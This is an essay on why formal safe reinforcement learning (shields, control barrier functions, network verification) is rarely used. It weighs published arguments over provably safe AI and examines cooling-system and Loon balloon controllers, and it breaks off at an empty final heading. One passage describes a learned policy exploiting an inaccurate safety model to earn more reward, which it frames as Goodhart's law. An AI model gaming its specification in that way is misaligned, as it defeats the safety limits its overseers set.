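# Does the non-use of formal safe reinforcement learning show that it cannot scale, or that adoption is slow?

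## What formal safe reinforcement learning promises, and what would count as adopting it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to make decisions by trial and error. The program, called an agent, observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that reflects how well the action turned out. Over many rounds, it adjusts its policy, the rule that gives an action for each state, to collect as much reward as possible. Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process, which specifies a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. When there are too many states to list, engineers represent the policy with a neural network. The Go program AlphaGo learned this way, and researchers have applied the same technique to driving, manufacturing and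 health care.

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an agent has to explore to find out what its actions do, so some of those actions will be harmful, and even after training nothing guarantees that it will never choose an unsafe one. Formal safe reinforcement learning aims to supply that guarantee through a mathematical proof that the controller satisfies a stated safety property, given a model of its environment. The environment model is a mathematical description of the controlled system and its surroundings.

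Researchers have published formal safe reinforcement learning methods since at least 2018, yet deployed learning controllers seem to rely on overrides, fallbacks and testing instead. Whether this is evidence about the methods depends on what they offer and what counts as adoption.

### Discouraging unsafe behaviour and proving its absence

Most work on safe reinforcement learning contains no proof of safety. The simplest approach subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever something bad happens, so the agent will risk the penalty if the other rewards are large enough. Suppose a delivery drone loses 100 points for a crash, and a shortcut carries a 1% chance of a crash. The shortcut loses one point on average, so if the time it saves is worth two points, an agent that maximises its expected reward will take it.

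Constrained optimisation measures safety separately from reward. The agent maximises its expected reward while keeping its expected cost within a ceiling. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the cost as a sum accumulated over a whole run. The ceiling usually applies to the average across runs, so if each crash adds 1 to the cost and the ceiling is 0.01, a policy that crashes in one run out of a hundred complies (ignoring the discount that these methods often apply to later events). The learner also has to estimate the cost from the runs it has seen, so training moves it towards compliance with the average but does not prove that it complies. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, grant that such policies may perform well in practice but warn that catastrophic failures can still occur once they are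 in use.

A large advantage of these methods is that nobody has to specify how the environment works. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) consider them promising where unsafe actions do no great damage. They distinguish soft constraints of this kind from probabilistic and hard guarantees, and reserve the term "provably safe" for hard guarantees that hold both during and after training. Formal safe reinforcement learning is a wider class that also includes proofs that the probability of an accident stays below a limit, and proofs about trained networks.

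### Shields

A shield is a component, computed from an environment model, that blocks or replaces actions whose risk exceeds a set limit. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a software library that builds shields. The user supplies an environment model, normally reduced to the features that matter for safety, such as a drone's position and the wind but not the air temperature. The user also specifies a safety property, such as "no collision within the next 20 moves", and a threshold for acceptable risk. Shielding also requires a function that translates what the agent observes into a state of the model.

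From the model and the property the software computes, once and before training, the risk of every action in every state:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′, h − 1)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all next states s′. The property covers h moves, and m(s′, h − 1) is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy could achieve from s′ over the remaining moves. The risk of an action is the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action now and follows the safest policy afterwards. The calculation works backwards from the bad states, for which m is 1.

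The shield then compares the action's risk with a threshold, and the action passes if its risk is at or below that threshold. A shield can apply this test before the agent chooses, offering it only the actions that pass, or afterwards, replacing a choice that fails. If no action passes, the library's first kind of shield allows only the actions with the least risk.

Suppose a drone is flying north beside a wall, one cell per move, and on each move the wind has a 5% chance of pushing it into the wall. If the next cell is past the end of the wall and the way onward is clear, the risk of flying north is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. A threshold of 0.05 allows the move, but a threshold of 0.03 blocks it, and the drone has to find another route. If the only way out of the next cell is one more move along the wall, m in that cell is 0.05, so the risk of entering it is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0975,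 and both thresholds block the move.

Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone under much the same conditions, with a 5% wind, a horizon of 20 moves and thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest and narrowest route, close to the buildings. The zero-risk shield sent it all the way round them. The two shields that tolerated some risk let it fly between the buildings at a slightly greater distance, and with them it learned faster and earned more reward than with the zero-risk shield or no shield.

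The threshold limits the risk of each move, but the total risk can still grow over many moves. Suppose the wall is long, but the drone could safely turn away from it at every cell. The risk of one more move along the wall is then 0.05 every time, because the calculation assumes that the drone will turn away next. A shield with a 0.05 threshold therefore allows each move. A drone that makes 20 of them in a row crashes with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

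Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but accept it, because a shield that tracks past risks tends to be conservative and hard to compute. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can guarantee safety and also leave every safe policy alone. For example, an agent might enter one of two rooms with equal probability, each with a safe door and a fatal one, under a specification that tolerates a 50% chance of death. A policy that takes the fatal door only in the first room meets the specification, and so does one that takes it only in the second. Under a policy that takes it in both, the agent is certain to die. The shield has information only about the room the agent is in. If it permits the fatal door in both rooms, it permits the third policy, and if it blocks either fatal door, it interferes with a policy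 that met the specification. Heck and colleagues do construct shields that bound the total probability of a violation, but these block some acceptable policies, and permissive versions can require a large record of past situations and choices.

The difficulty disappears if the designer demands absolute safety. The model then contains no probabilities, and an imaginary opponent chooses the wind. The software identifies every state from which the opponent can force a crash whatever the drone does, and the shield keeps the drone out of those states. Such a shield never interferes with a policy that was already absolutely safe. But it rules out any action with even a tiny chance of disaster, which in some settings leaves very few actions available.

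All of this requires someone to write the model, the property, the threshold and the translation function by hand, plus a replacement action if the shield overwrites actions. The guarantee depends on how accurate the model and the translation function are. A shield can ensure that the drone never enters a state marked "collision", but if the vision system mistakes a glass façade for open sky, the shield looks up the wrong state.

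### Control barrier functions

Shields in this form suit systems with a finite list of states. Cars, robot arms and aircraft move continuously, and control engineers have a separate tradition for them. A control barrier function is a function of the state, usually written h, whose value the controller keeps from falling below zero, which keeps the system in a safe set. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the condition that h must meet. At every state there has to be some available control input u such that

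dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under that input, and α is an increasing function that is zero at zero. Well inside the safe set h is large, so the right-hand side is a large negative number and h may fall quickly. At the edge h is zero, the right-hand side is zero too, and h may not fall at all. The central theorem is that any controller which always obeys the inequality, and whose output does not change too abruptly with the state, keeps the system in the safe set (given a mild condition on how h behaves at the edge).

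Engineers protect a learned policy by adding a filter. The policy proposes an input, and the filter solves a small optimisation problem at each moment to find the closest input that satisfies the inequality. If the proposed input already satisfies the inequality, the filter leaves it unchanged.

A car that approaches a stationary obstacle shows where the work lies. The tempting choice for h is the gap to the obstacle. It fails, because a car with no gap left and some speed cannot stop in time whatever the brakes do. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, give the standard repair, which subtracts the stopping distance:

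h = gap − v² / (2a)

with v the speed and a the strongest braking available. At 20 m/s and 5 m/s² the stopping distance is 400/10 = 40 m. With 40 m left h is zero, and the controller must brake with full force. The function α decides how early the filter steps in before that. If α(h) is simply h (with time in seconds), the filter forbids any further acceleration at 60 m, demands at least 2.5 m/s² of braking if the car is still doing 20 m/s at 50 m, and demands the full 5 m/s² at 40 m. The formula remains in use: *Maximal Controlled Invariant-MPC* (2026) applies it to a wheeled robot that must avoid a round obstacle one metre in radius.

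The states where this h is zero or more form a control-invariant set, meaning that from any state in the set, some permitted control can always keep the system inside it. The states with a positive gap do not form such a set. The filter's optimisation problem is guaranteed to have a solution only if the set is control-invariant. Chen and colleagues note that engineers have often used barrier functions without such a set, for instance by assuming that the actuators can deliver unlimited force, and that safety then depends on tuning. A controller that contains a control barrier function therefore may not have a proof behind it, which matters for anyone counting proofs.

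Finding the set takes one line of algebra for the braking car, but it is far harder for most machines, and gets harder as the number of state variables grows. Chen and colleagues get around this by starting with a small set that is plainly invariant, such as all states in which the car stands still, and choosing a fixed backup manoeuvre, such as full braking. Every state from which the manoeuvre reaches the small set within a given time, without an accident on the way, belongs to a larger invariant set. The controller can check whether a state belongs to this larger set by simulating the manoeuvre while driving. Yun and colleagues use reinforcement learning to find the backup manoeuvre. The learned manoeuvre needs no proof of its own, since the simulation shows at each moment whether it works, but the small starting set and the controller that keeps the system there still need one.

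People must supply by hand the equations of motion, the actuator limits, the function α, and either h itself or a starting set to build it from. Yun and colleagues assume that the equations are known and deterministic. If they are wrong, the car can crash. On a wet road that allows braking at only 3 m/s², the stopping distance is about 67 m, so a driver who waits until 40 m away to brake hits the obstacle at nearly 13 m/s. Ames and colleagues point out that a controller that obeys the inequality will steer a system back towards the safe set after noise or modelling error has pushed it out. This helps a robot that has strayed from its lane, but not a car that has already hit something. Assuming the worst road in advance keeps the proof valid, but the car then brakes earlier than it needs to on dry roads.

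### Neural network verification

Shields and barrier filters treat the learned policy as a black box and guard against unsafe outputs. Neural network verification analyzes the network itself to prove that its outputs satisfy a property for every input in a given region. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a small robot whose network takes distance readings from a laser scanner and scores three actions: forward, left and right. The robot takes the action with the highest score. For a situation with an obstacle directly ahead, the engineer takes the sensor readings, allows each to vary by some margin for noise, and seeks a proof that forward never scores highest in the resulting region. Because the readings vary continuously, the region contains infinitely many inputs, and no number of tests could cover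 it.

One family of tools translates the network and the negation of the property into logical constraints and searches for an input that satisfies them all. Such an input is a concrete failure for the engineer to study. If the search establishes that there is none, the property holds. The other family passes the whole region of inputs through the network layer by layer and computes bounds on the outputs. If the bounds are 0.1 to 0.4 for forward and 0.5 to 0.9 for left, left always scores higher, which completes the proof. If the upper bound for forward were 0.6, the ranges would overlap. Because the bounds are deliberately loose, this result would be inconclusive, and the tool would split the region in two and try again on each half. Both approaches take exponential time in the worst case.

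The user writes only the region and the property. This kind of verification is convenient because it needs no environment model, and Marzari and colleagues describe it as the most mature of the tools for checking learned policies. Without that model, however, the proof covers only one decision in the chosen region, and it doesn't cover situations for which nobody wrote a property. A robot that never drives straight at a wall it has noticed may still turn left into a dead end and have no way out ten moves later. Marzari and colleagues make the general point that a policy can be sound at each step and still violate safety through errors that build up over a long run.

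To prove something about a whole run, the engineer must combine the network with a model of the environment and track the set of reachable states forward in time. The bounds loosen with each step, and the proof depends on the model, as a shield does. A single-step proof is best treated as one component of formal safe reinforcement learning, because it establishes a fact about the network and still needs a model to connect that fact to what the machine will do.

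### What would count as adoption

"Nobody uses it" can mean several things, so it helps to separate four degrees of adoption.

The first is a research demonstration, in which someone proves a safety property for a learned controller in a simulation or on a benchmark problem, as with the delivery drone in its grid of cells. The second is a supervised trial, in which the controller with its proof runs a physical machine for a limited time. The third is routine use in a product, where customers or operators depend on the controller day to day and the manufacturer relies partly on the proof, or on the component that rests on it, for safety. The fourth is acceptance by a regulator, which takes the proof as evidence that the product is safe. The strongest form of acceptance is certification credit, where a regulator accepts a method's results in place of evidence it would otherwise require, such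 as unit tests.

The degrees are not strictly sequential. A warehouse operator could run shielded robots for years without asking any authority to look at the proof, and so reach the third degree without the fourth.

Every degree of adoption requires both a learned controller and a proof. Ames and colleagues report an experiment in which barrier functions kept a small wheeled robot in its lane and at a safe distance from another robot ahead. This was a trial on real equipment, but it does not meet the first condition because the underlying controller was a conventional one. A barrier function without an invariant set does not meet the proof requirement. Runtime assurance, in which a monitor switches control from an untrusted controller to a trusted fallback when a limit is near, may also fail to meet it, because the monitor may not have been proven correct.

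Könighofer and colleagues write that shielding for reinforcement learning started in computer games and has only recently reached robotics and autonomous driving, in what they call first steps. That places shielding at the first degree, with some movement towards the second.

There are three possible readings of why these methods are unused, and more than one may be right, since what is true of a warehouse robot may not be true of a car in traffic. The infeasibility reading is that the methods cannot provide useful guarantees at the scale practice needs. The adoption-lag reading is that formal methods take decades to move from research into industry. The low-demand reading is that the methods are feasible, but people think cheaper assurance is good enough.

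## The argument from non-use and the replies to it

Andrew Dickson (2024) made the fullest published case for treating non-use as evidence of infeasibility. He was writing about advanced AI in general, and he criticized two proposals for making it safe by proof. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that the only guaranteed way to control artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any task as well as a human expert) is to build it so that it provably satisfies requirements set by people, and that AI tools would soon make this feasible. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) described a wider family of approaches with three components. These are a model of the environment (the "world model"), a safety specification that states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that certifies that the AI system satisfies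 the specification relative to the model.

A shield fits this description because the delivery drone's model of wind and buildings, its no-collision property and the calculation of risk correspond to the three components. Formal safe reinforcement learning is therefore a small and fairly modest example of the approaches Dickson criticized, and some of his points apply to it better than others.

### Dickson's inference

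Dickson points out that existing DNA synthesisers and drones come with no proof that nobody can make smallpox with the former or that the latter cannot crash. Such proofs would be worth a great deal of money even if nobody worried about AI, so he reasons that several examples would come to mind if they were remotely practical. He finds none, and concludes that engineers should be sceptical of anyone who promises such proofs soon.

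The closest example Dickson finds is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. By his account, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to guarantee that the onboard software would not fail because of bugs in its own code. They proved nothing about the landing itself or about hardware faults, such as a short circuit or a defective transistor in the lander's computer. Dickson adds that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and cites an analysis in which software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

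He uses the case to show how little the proof covered, but it also shows that a customer with a lot to lose will pay for a proof that covers a fifth of the risk. This supports his inference, which depends on people adopting practical proofs, but it also means that a proof can be worth having without covering the whole outcome.

Proofs in formal safe reinforcement learning hold only relative to a model of the environment, and Dickson accepts proofs of that kind. He expects formal verification to make cars and drones safer by checking proofs about approximate models on board, in real time, but he rules out a guarantee that a car will not crash. There are examples of the weaker, model-based kind of proof. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues published a formal verification of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration has since deployed.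 Their proof covered part of the problem and assumed that the aircraft respond correctly and have no mechanical faults.

Dickson also argues that proofs about the physical world should be hard to get, mostly for reasons that concern biology and people. To prove a DNA sequence harmless, he argues, one would have to simulate a virus in a human body for years, when the leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. A robot arm is easier to model because its equations of motion are known and its sensors measure most of the state that matters. But his point that someone has to check that the physical system matches the model used in the proof also applies to robots and cars. For example, a model that assumes a car can brake at 5 m/s² no longer matches the car once its brakes are too worn to do so.

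### What the inference needs

Applied to learned controllers, the argument is that if useful safety proofs were feasible, somebody would be using them in products, and since nobody seems to be, they are not feasible. The first premise holds only if the guarantee is valuable to someone, those people know about it and have had time to adopt it, and no easier alternative works almost as well. Non-use suggests adoption lag if potential users lack knowledge or time, and low demand if the guarantee is worth little or an alternative is good enough.

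The guarantee is useful, though less so than the ones Dickson imagined. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI in the physical world, notes that people easily make mistakes when writing the specification, and a car maker with a proof about braking still has to find out how slippery the roads get. The proof is most useful where the model captures most of what can go wrong, as it might for a robot arm in a cage, and less useful where pedestrians and other drivers cause much of the danger.

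Formal safe reinforcement learning requires knowledge that few engineers have. According to the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026), few software engineers have historically been able to use formal verification tools, and producing verified software took an enormous amount of labour. Anyone who wants to shield a learned policy must also understand reinforcement learning. Still, this shortage of expertise explains non-use by a small robot maker better than non-use by a large car company, which can hire specialists if it thinks they are worth the money.

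How long people have had to adopt the technology depends on which technology is meant. Alan Turing proved properties of a program in 1949, so formal verification in general has had more than seventy years, while formal safe reinforcement learning has had about eight. Whether eight years is long enough depends on how quickly earlier formal methods reached products, which Dickson's argument does not cover.

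The last premise, that no cheaper substitute will do, looks weakest. In 1996 Tony Hoare, a founder of program verification, asked how software had become so reliable without proof. Steve Omohundro, Tegmark's co-author and a firm advocate of formal methods, says they are rare in software because testing is pretty good and programmers can fix errors that show up later. He says chip makers use formal methods more because hardware mistakes cost much more to correct.

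Testing can give a numerical bound on risk. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of an autonomous vehicle that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, which suggests a failure rate below one per million miles. But a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37% chance of covering a million miles without one, and it takes three million clean miles to bring that chance down to 5%. Bounding a failure rate a hundred times lower takes a hundred times the mileage. The inference also fails if conditions change, for instance if human drivers become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them. So testing is a practical substitute for formal methods when failures are mild or frequent enough to count, but much less so when they are rare and severe.

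Engineers accept testing despite its gaps. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) describes testing and simulation as widely used, although they offer no formal guarantees and lack adequate measures of coverage. It also says that formal verification has serious problems of scale. These observations support different explanations for non-use, and either could explain why a company tests its controllers but proves nothing about them.

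For reinforcement learning, then, the premises about time and substitutes are the weakest. The claim of non-use also needs checking, because Dickson's test is whether examples come to mind, and a company may have no reason to publish how it assures the safety of its controllers.

### Omohundro on need, tools and design

Omohundro concedes that the limited use of formal methods is some evidence of big obstacles, but argues that the past is a poor guide because both the need for proof and the technology for producing it are changing fast.

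The growing need for formal methods comes from attackers. Testing measures how often a system fails under ordinary use, but an attacker searches for inputs that make it fail, and Omohundro expects AI to make these easy to find. If he is right, testing will no longer be an adequate substitute for formal methods where someone wants the system to fail, as with power grids and perhaps cars. It may remain adequate for parcel-sorting robots, which few people have reason to attack.

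It does, however, have a learning algorithm, which can cause similar trouble. Omohundro offers bridge building as a model for formal safety, because engineers have reliable design rules and a computer could prove that a new design follows them. One critic replied that the rules work because the people using them want the bridge to stand, and that a designer who wanted it to collapse could obey every rule and still produce one that fell. Training can exploit the same kind of gap without any intent to cause a crash, because it pushes a policy towards whatever earns the most reward within its limits. If the drone's model understates the wind beside one building, and the quickest route runs past that building, the drone will learn to fly there. Dalrymple and colleagues call the general problem Goodhart's law. A measure that tracks safety in normal conditions may stop tracking it once a system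 optimises against it, so the specification has to be very accurate.

There is now some evidence about tools. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported that the success rate of automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. When AI systems had to write both programs and proofs that they were correct, they succeeded on 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Earlier that year, *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, a round-up of research, reported that the best model completed only 3.6% of proofs on the Verina benchmark when given one attempt at each. The tests differ, so the numbers do not form a trend, but they make it hard to argue that proof writing will remain a job for a few specialists.

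All these figures concern program code. Dickson had already granted that AI would help with proving theorems, but he doubted that it would help much with modelling the world or specifying what counts as harm. In reinforcement learning, once somebody has written the drone's environment model, software computes the shield automatically, and a better theorem prover does not make the model more accurate. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists sound abstractions of physical laws as still challenging to construct. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write environment models as programs, but they expect predictive accuracy to be a main difficulty. The improvement Omohundro points to is therefore real, but it mostly affects parts of the work other than modelling and specification.

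Omohundro's argument about design transfers much better. He argues that nobody needs to verify every program, because engineers can choose to build ones that are easy to verify. He offers this as a reply to sceptics, who sometimes cite the halting problem, the theorem that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever finish. For example, engineers can take a search routine whose running time nobody can predict and add a time limit, with a safe default for when the limit expires. The whole system then has a provable bound on its running time.

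Shields and barrier filters apply the same approach to a neural network by placing a simpler component between the policy and the motors. This rebuts one argument that formal safe reinforcement learning cannot scale, which is that learned policies are too complicated for anything to be proved about a system that contains them. It leaves open whether the simpler component can be built for a machine that customers want, and at what price.

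### Ammann on cautious models

Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, answered Dickson and other critics in 2025. She agrees that no model matches the world exactly, but argues that the proof needs only a sound over-approximation, meaning a model that allows for everything the real system might do, and possibly for much that it never would. For instance, the model need not predict a machine's exact temperature if it can establish that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees.

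For the braking car, the wet-road figure of 3 m/s² is also sound on dry roads, where it only makes the car brake earlier than necessary. To allow for ice, the engineer might lower the figure to 0.5 m/s². The model is still sound, but the stopping distance from 20 m/s is now 400 metres, so the car is useless in town. Over-approximation can always keep a proof valid in this way, but whether the resulting controller works well enough has to be determined for each machine.

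Ammann's own example is a table-tennis robot with a learned controller, which Google DeepMind trained in a simulation fitted to real data. The contact between the soft rubber and the ball was the hardest part to model. The engineers represented it with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. But as Ammann acknowledges, nobody has a certified bound on the error of that approximation. Her argument needs such a bound, and the example shows only that engineers can build useful models of awkward physics. She suggests that a monitor could compare the robot's observations with the model and switch to a backup controller when they diverge.

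She also argues that a proof need not cover a long period. In a design called black-box simplex, an advanced controller runs the machine, with a simpler, trusted controller as a backup. At each step the system checks that the backup could still recover if the advanced controller carried on for another step or two. If it couldn't, the system switches to the backup. The design carries over to reinforcement learning almost unchanged, since barrier functions with a backup manoeuvre work in much the same way. The learned policy needs to be checked only over the next moment, but the proof about the backup has to cover the entire recovery.

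Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula that shows why short horizons are attractive. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy provably meets its specification over n steps according to the model. Then it will meet the specification in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in a thousand, this is 98% over 20 steps and 37% over 1,000. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 1,000 steps in 100 seconds. The true probability may be much higher, because many wrong predictions do no harm. Splitting the run into short stretches does not by itself improve the total, since the machine still takes all the steps, but it helps if the check between stretches detects that the model has started to go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can simply switch off a car's controller mid-journey, so a trustworthy backup has to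 be ready.

Finally, Ammann limits the claim to domains that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaotic behaviour. She names electrical grids and supply chains as good candidates and rules out chatbots and problems that depend on what individual people do. This restriction damages a plan for controlling advanced AI much more than it damages reinforcement learning, where many tasks are already narrow. Nobody has a specification for "never give harmful advice", but Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers who design automatic controllers routinely write safety specifications, such as keeping a drone inside a safe region.

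Ammann now directs a research programme on these ideas at ARIA, a British government research agency, and its spending shows where progress has come most easily. She explained in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that faster AI progress had led the programme to move £18 million from training AI models to building tools for modelling and proof. Its first area of application is cybersecurity. She is more guarded about physical systems with neural controllers, because a direct proof that a network keeps a power grid stable may not be tractable. The programme is turning instead to neural certificates, which are functions that a computer learns and then checks. One example is a learned control barrier function, which takes much less work to check than to find. The programme ends in 2027, so these are mostly plans rather than results.

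### Hatfield-Dodds's rejoinder

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests programs by searching for inputs that break a stated property. He likes formal verification but objects to what its advocates claim for it. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he argued that the three-part scheme of model, specification and verifier only moves the original problem into the model, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather people spent that time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly whether it will.

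Dalrymple and colleagues replied to this kind of objection that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and an environment model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair point about learned controllers, because a monitor can check a written assumption such as "the brakes deliver at least 3 m/s²" while the car is moving. But it does not put proof and testing on an equal footing. A test drive on a real road includes the real friction, whether or not anyone thought to model it. The weakness of testing is that it assumes tomorrow's roads will resemble today's. An engineer choosing between the two methods has to decide which assumption is safer, and for a machine that does the same job in the same building every day, the assumption behind testing looks quite safe.

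Hatfield-Dodds also argues that formal tools cannot handle the networks themselves, since even a small language model has a few billion parameters. Ammann largely agrees but replies that her approach does not involve verifying such networks. The objection is weaker for controllers, whose networks can be small enough for verification tools to analyse. But whatever a network's size, a proof that treats its arithmetic as exact may not hold for the program that runs, because computers round numbers.

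Ammann's 2025 reply did not persuade him. He complained that advocates use closed, well-understood domains to show that proofs are feasible, but powerful AI in the open world to show that proofs are needed. Reinforcement learning has a milder version of this mismatch. An accurate model is easiest to write for a robot in a fenced-off cell, where testing and the fence already provide most of the safety. A guarantee would be worth far more for a car in city traffic, where an accurate model is much harder to write. If learned controllers mostly fall into one of these two groups, low demand explains non-use in the first and infeasibility explains it in the second.

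Hatfield-Dodds's last objection was that the whole programme was "vaporware", because nobody had demonstrated it. A defender replied that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* was less than a year old and that funded projects were under way. Hatfield-Dodds has backed his view with a bet of $10,000 against $1,000 from one of the paper's co-authors. He wins if, by the end of 2026, there is no formally verified design for a mechanical lock that nobody can pick, with at least three copies made. If there is such a lock, he loses if it withstands credible attempts by experts to pick it until the end of 2027.

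The charge would be unfair if applied to reinforcement learning, because researchers have already demonstrated shields and barrier filters. But critics can fairly ask for an example of a product whose maker relies on one.

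## What safety rests on in fielded learning controllers

Engineers have published first-hand accounts of at least five learned controllers that ran real equipment. DeepMind and Google built two of them, to cool data centres and commercial buildings. The others steered the Loon internet balloons, operated two valves in a Japanese chemical plant and helped the four-legged robot Spot to walk. None of the accounts contains a safety proof. The engineers used different methods instead, and some would have had a better chance than others of getting a proof if they had wanted one.

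### Cooling systems

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) described a system that had taken direct control of cooling in several Google data centres and was saving about 30% of the energy. Every five minutes, neural networks take readings from thousands of sensors and predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The system then picks the combination predicted to use the least energy among those that meet its safety constraints.

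Google used eight safety mechanisms. The software discards any action about which it has low confidence and checks the rest against limits that the operators wrote. The data centre's own control system checks the chosen commands again when it receives them. If the plant still breaks a limit, the plant moves smoothly to a neutral state, and the rules that previously ran the cooling serve as a backup. The operators can also take over at any time. Gamble and Gao call the two checks "two-layer verification", but they only compare commands with lists of limits and do not prove how the plant will respond.

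Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe a successor in far more detail in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. With Trane, a maker of building equipment, they ran it for three months at a university and three months at a block of shops and flats, alternating days with Trane's rule-based controller. The learning agent used 9% less energy than Trane's controller at one site and 13% less at the other. It chose settings such as water temperatures and pump flows, subject to 59 limits on the settings and 24 on the resulting sensor readings.

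Limits on settings are easy to guarantee, because the software never generates a command outside them. Limits on sensor readings depend on how the building responds. To predict this, the team trained ten neural networks, each from a different random start, to estimate the most extreme reading over the next 15 minutes. An action survives only if

μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation, u is the limit and α, which sets the degree of caution, is 1. Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F and the average prediction is 44.2°F. If the networks differ by 0.5°F the sum is 44.7 and the action passes, but if they differ by 1°F the sum is 45.2 and it fails.

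This is close to a shield, with a learned predictor in place of a written environment model, but nobody has bounded the predictor's error. All ten networks learn from the same data, so their predictions can agree and still be wrong. Early versions did not use the proposed action at all, because the old controller had made the same choices so consistently that the networks could predict well without using them. The team caught this with tests drawn from engineering knowledge. One test changed the number of chillers from two to one and checked whether the predicted energy use changed as it should. The combined score on such tests became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

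Luo and colleagues write that they found it impossible to guarantee hard limits on future sensor readings. Developers rarely say publicly why they had no guarantee, and this statement favours the infeasibility reading, though their reasons are more mixed. They had no accurate simulator of the plant, the weather is random, chillers lose performance as dirt builds up, and sensors drift. They also say that physics-based models of buildings are possible but take an effort that is hard to justify for older buildings. Reinforcement learning was attractive partly because it avoided developing and maintaining such a model for each building, and a shield would have brought back much of that work.

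No one was demanding a guarantee either. The developers could tolerate a small amount of violation, and the rule-based controller broke the sensor limits about as often as the learned one. So for a comfort limit in a shopping centre, cost and low demand explain the lack of a proof at least as well as the idea that a proof is impossible.

Another building controller did use a recognised safe reinforcement learning method. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) reports that learned agents took over the heating and cooling of a 15,000-square-metre building in northern Europe in 2020, after training in a digital twin (a simulation of that building). The method was Lagrangian relaxation, a form of constrained optimisation that penalises violations, so it does not prove that the constraints will be met.

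The later history of these systems is hard to establish. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes Google's system as in use across its data centres, but dates the deployment from 2016, when staff still carried out the recommendations by hand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the Trane work as two field experiments, with no broad or lasting rollout. It also does not count the data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the public descriptions would fit ordinary predictive control. Luo and colleagues, however, call their own algorithm reinforcement learning and say the data-centre algorithm was similar. The label matters little for safety here, since a shield could guard either kind of controller.

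### The Loon balloons

Loon, a sister company of Google, flew balloons in the stratosphere to provide mobile internet access. A balloon could only go up or down, so it steered by finding a height where the wind blew the right way. *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) reports that a neural network learned to do this from tens of millions of hours of simulated flight. In July 2019, the network flew a balloon over Peru and kept it closer to its target than the old software kept a nearby balloon. Loon then tested the network on several balloons over the Pacific, for 39 days and nearly 3,000 flight hours, before moving it into normal operations.

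Candido, Loon's former chief technology officer, says that a "safety assurance layer" was wrapped around the network to keep it driving safely, but he doesn't explain how the layer worked. The Balloon Learning Environment, a public simulator of the same task, gives some idea. In the simulator, a balloon fails if it runs out of power, flies too low, or lets its internal pressure rise or fall too far. A safety layer partly protects against each of these, but critical failures can still happen in extreme conditions. Loon's own layer may have been stricter. *Loon Library* (Alexander, Alvidrez and colleagues, 2021) reports that flight engineers also supervised the fleet around the clock and were responsible for its safety.

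For at least one of these failures, a proof looks to have been within reach. At night the balloon runs on its battery, so a natural barrier function is

h = charge − (essential power × time until sunrise)

If the essential equipment draws 100 watts and sunrise is eight hours away, the balloon needs 800 watt-hours. With 900 watt-hours left, the controller can use 100 to pump in air and descend, and then it must stop pumping. It can still climb, because letting air out takes almost no energy. The proof needs an upper limit on the power draw, a lower limit on what a cold battery delivers, and a small reserve for the first weak sunlight. It is no harder than the proof for the braking car, and the review of barrier functions by Ames and colleagues came out in 2019, the year of the Peru flight. Pressure would be harder to handle, because it depends on how much sunlight and heat from below warm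 the gas.

If Loon had no proof about the battery, infeasibility alone cannot explain why. But the safety layer may well have contained this calculation without anyone writing it up as a theorem.

Loon closed in 2021, so its controller is no longer in service, but the technique seems to have stayed in use. According to the US Naval Research Laboratory's *About RL HAB*, the balloon maker Aerostar has also used deep reinforcement learning to suggest altitudes for its balloons.

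### The distillation column

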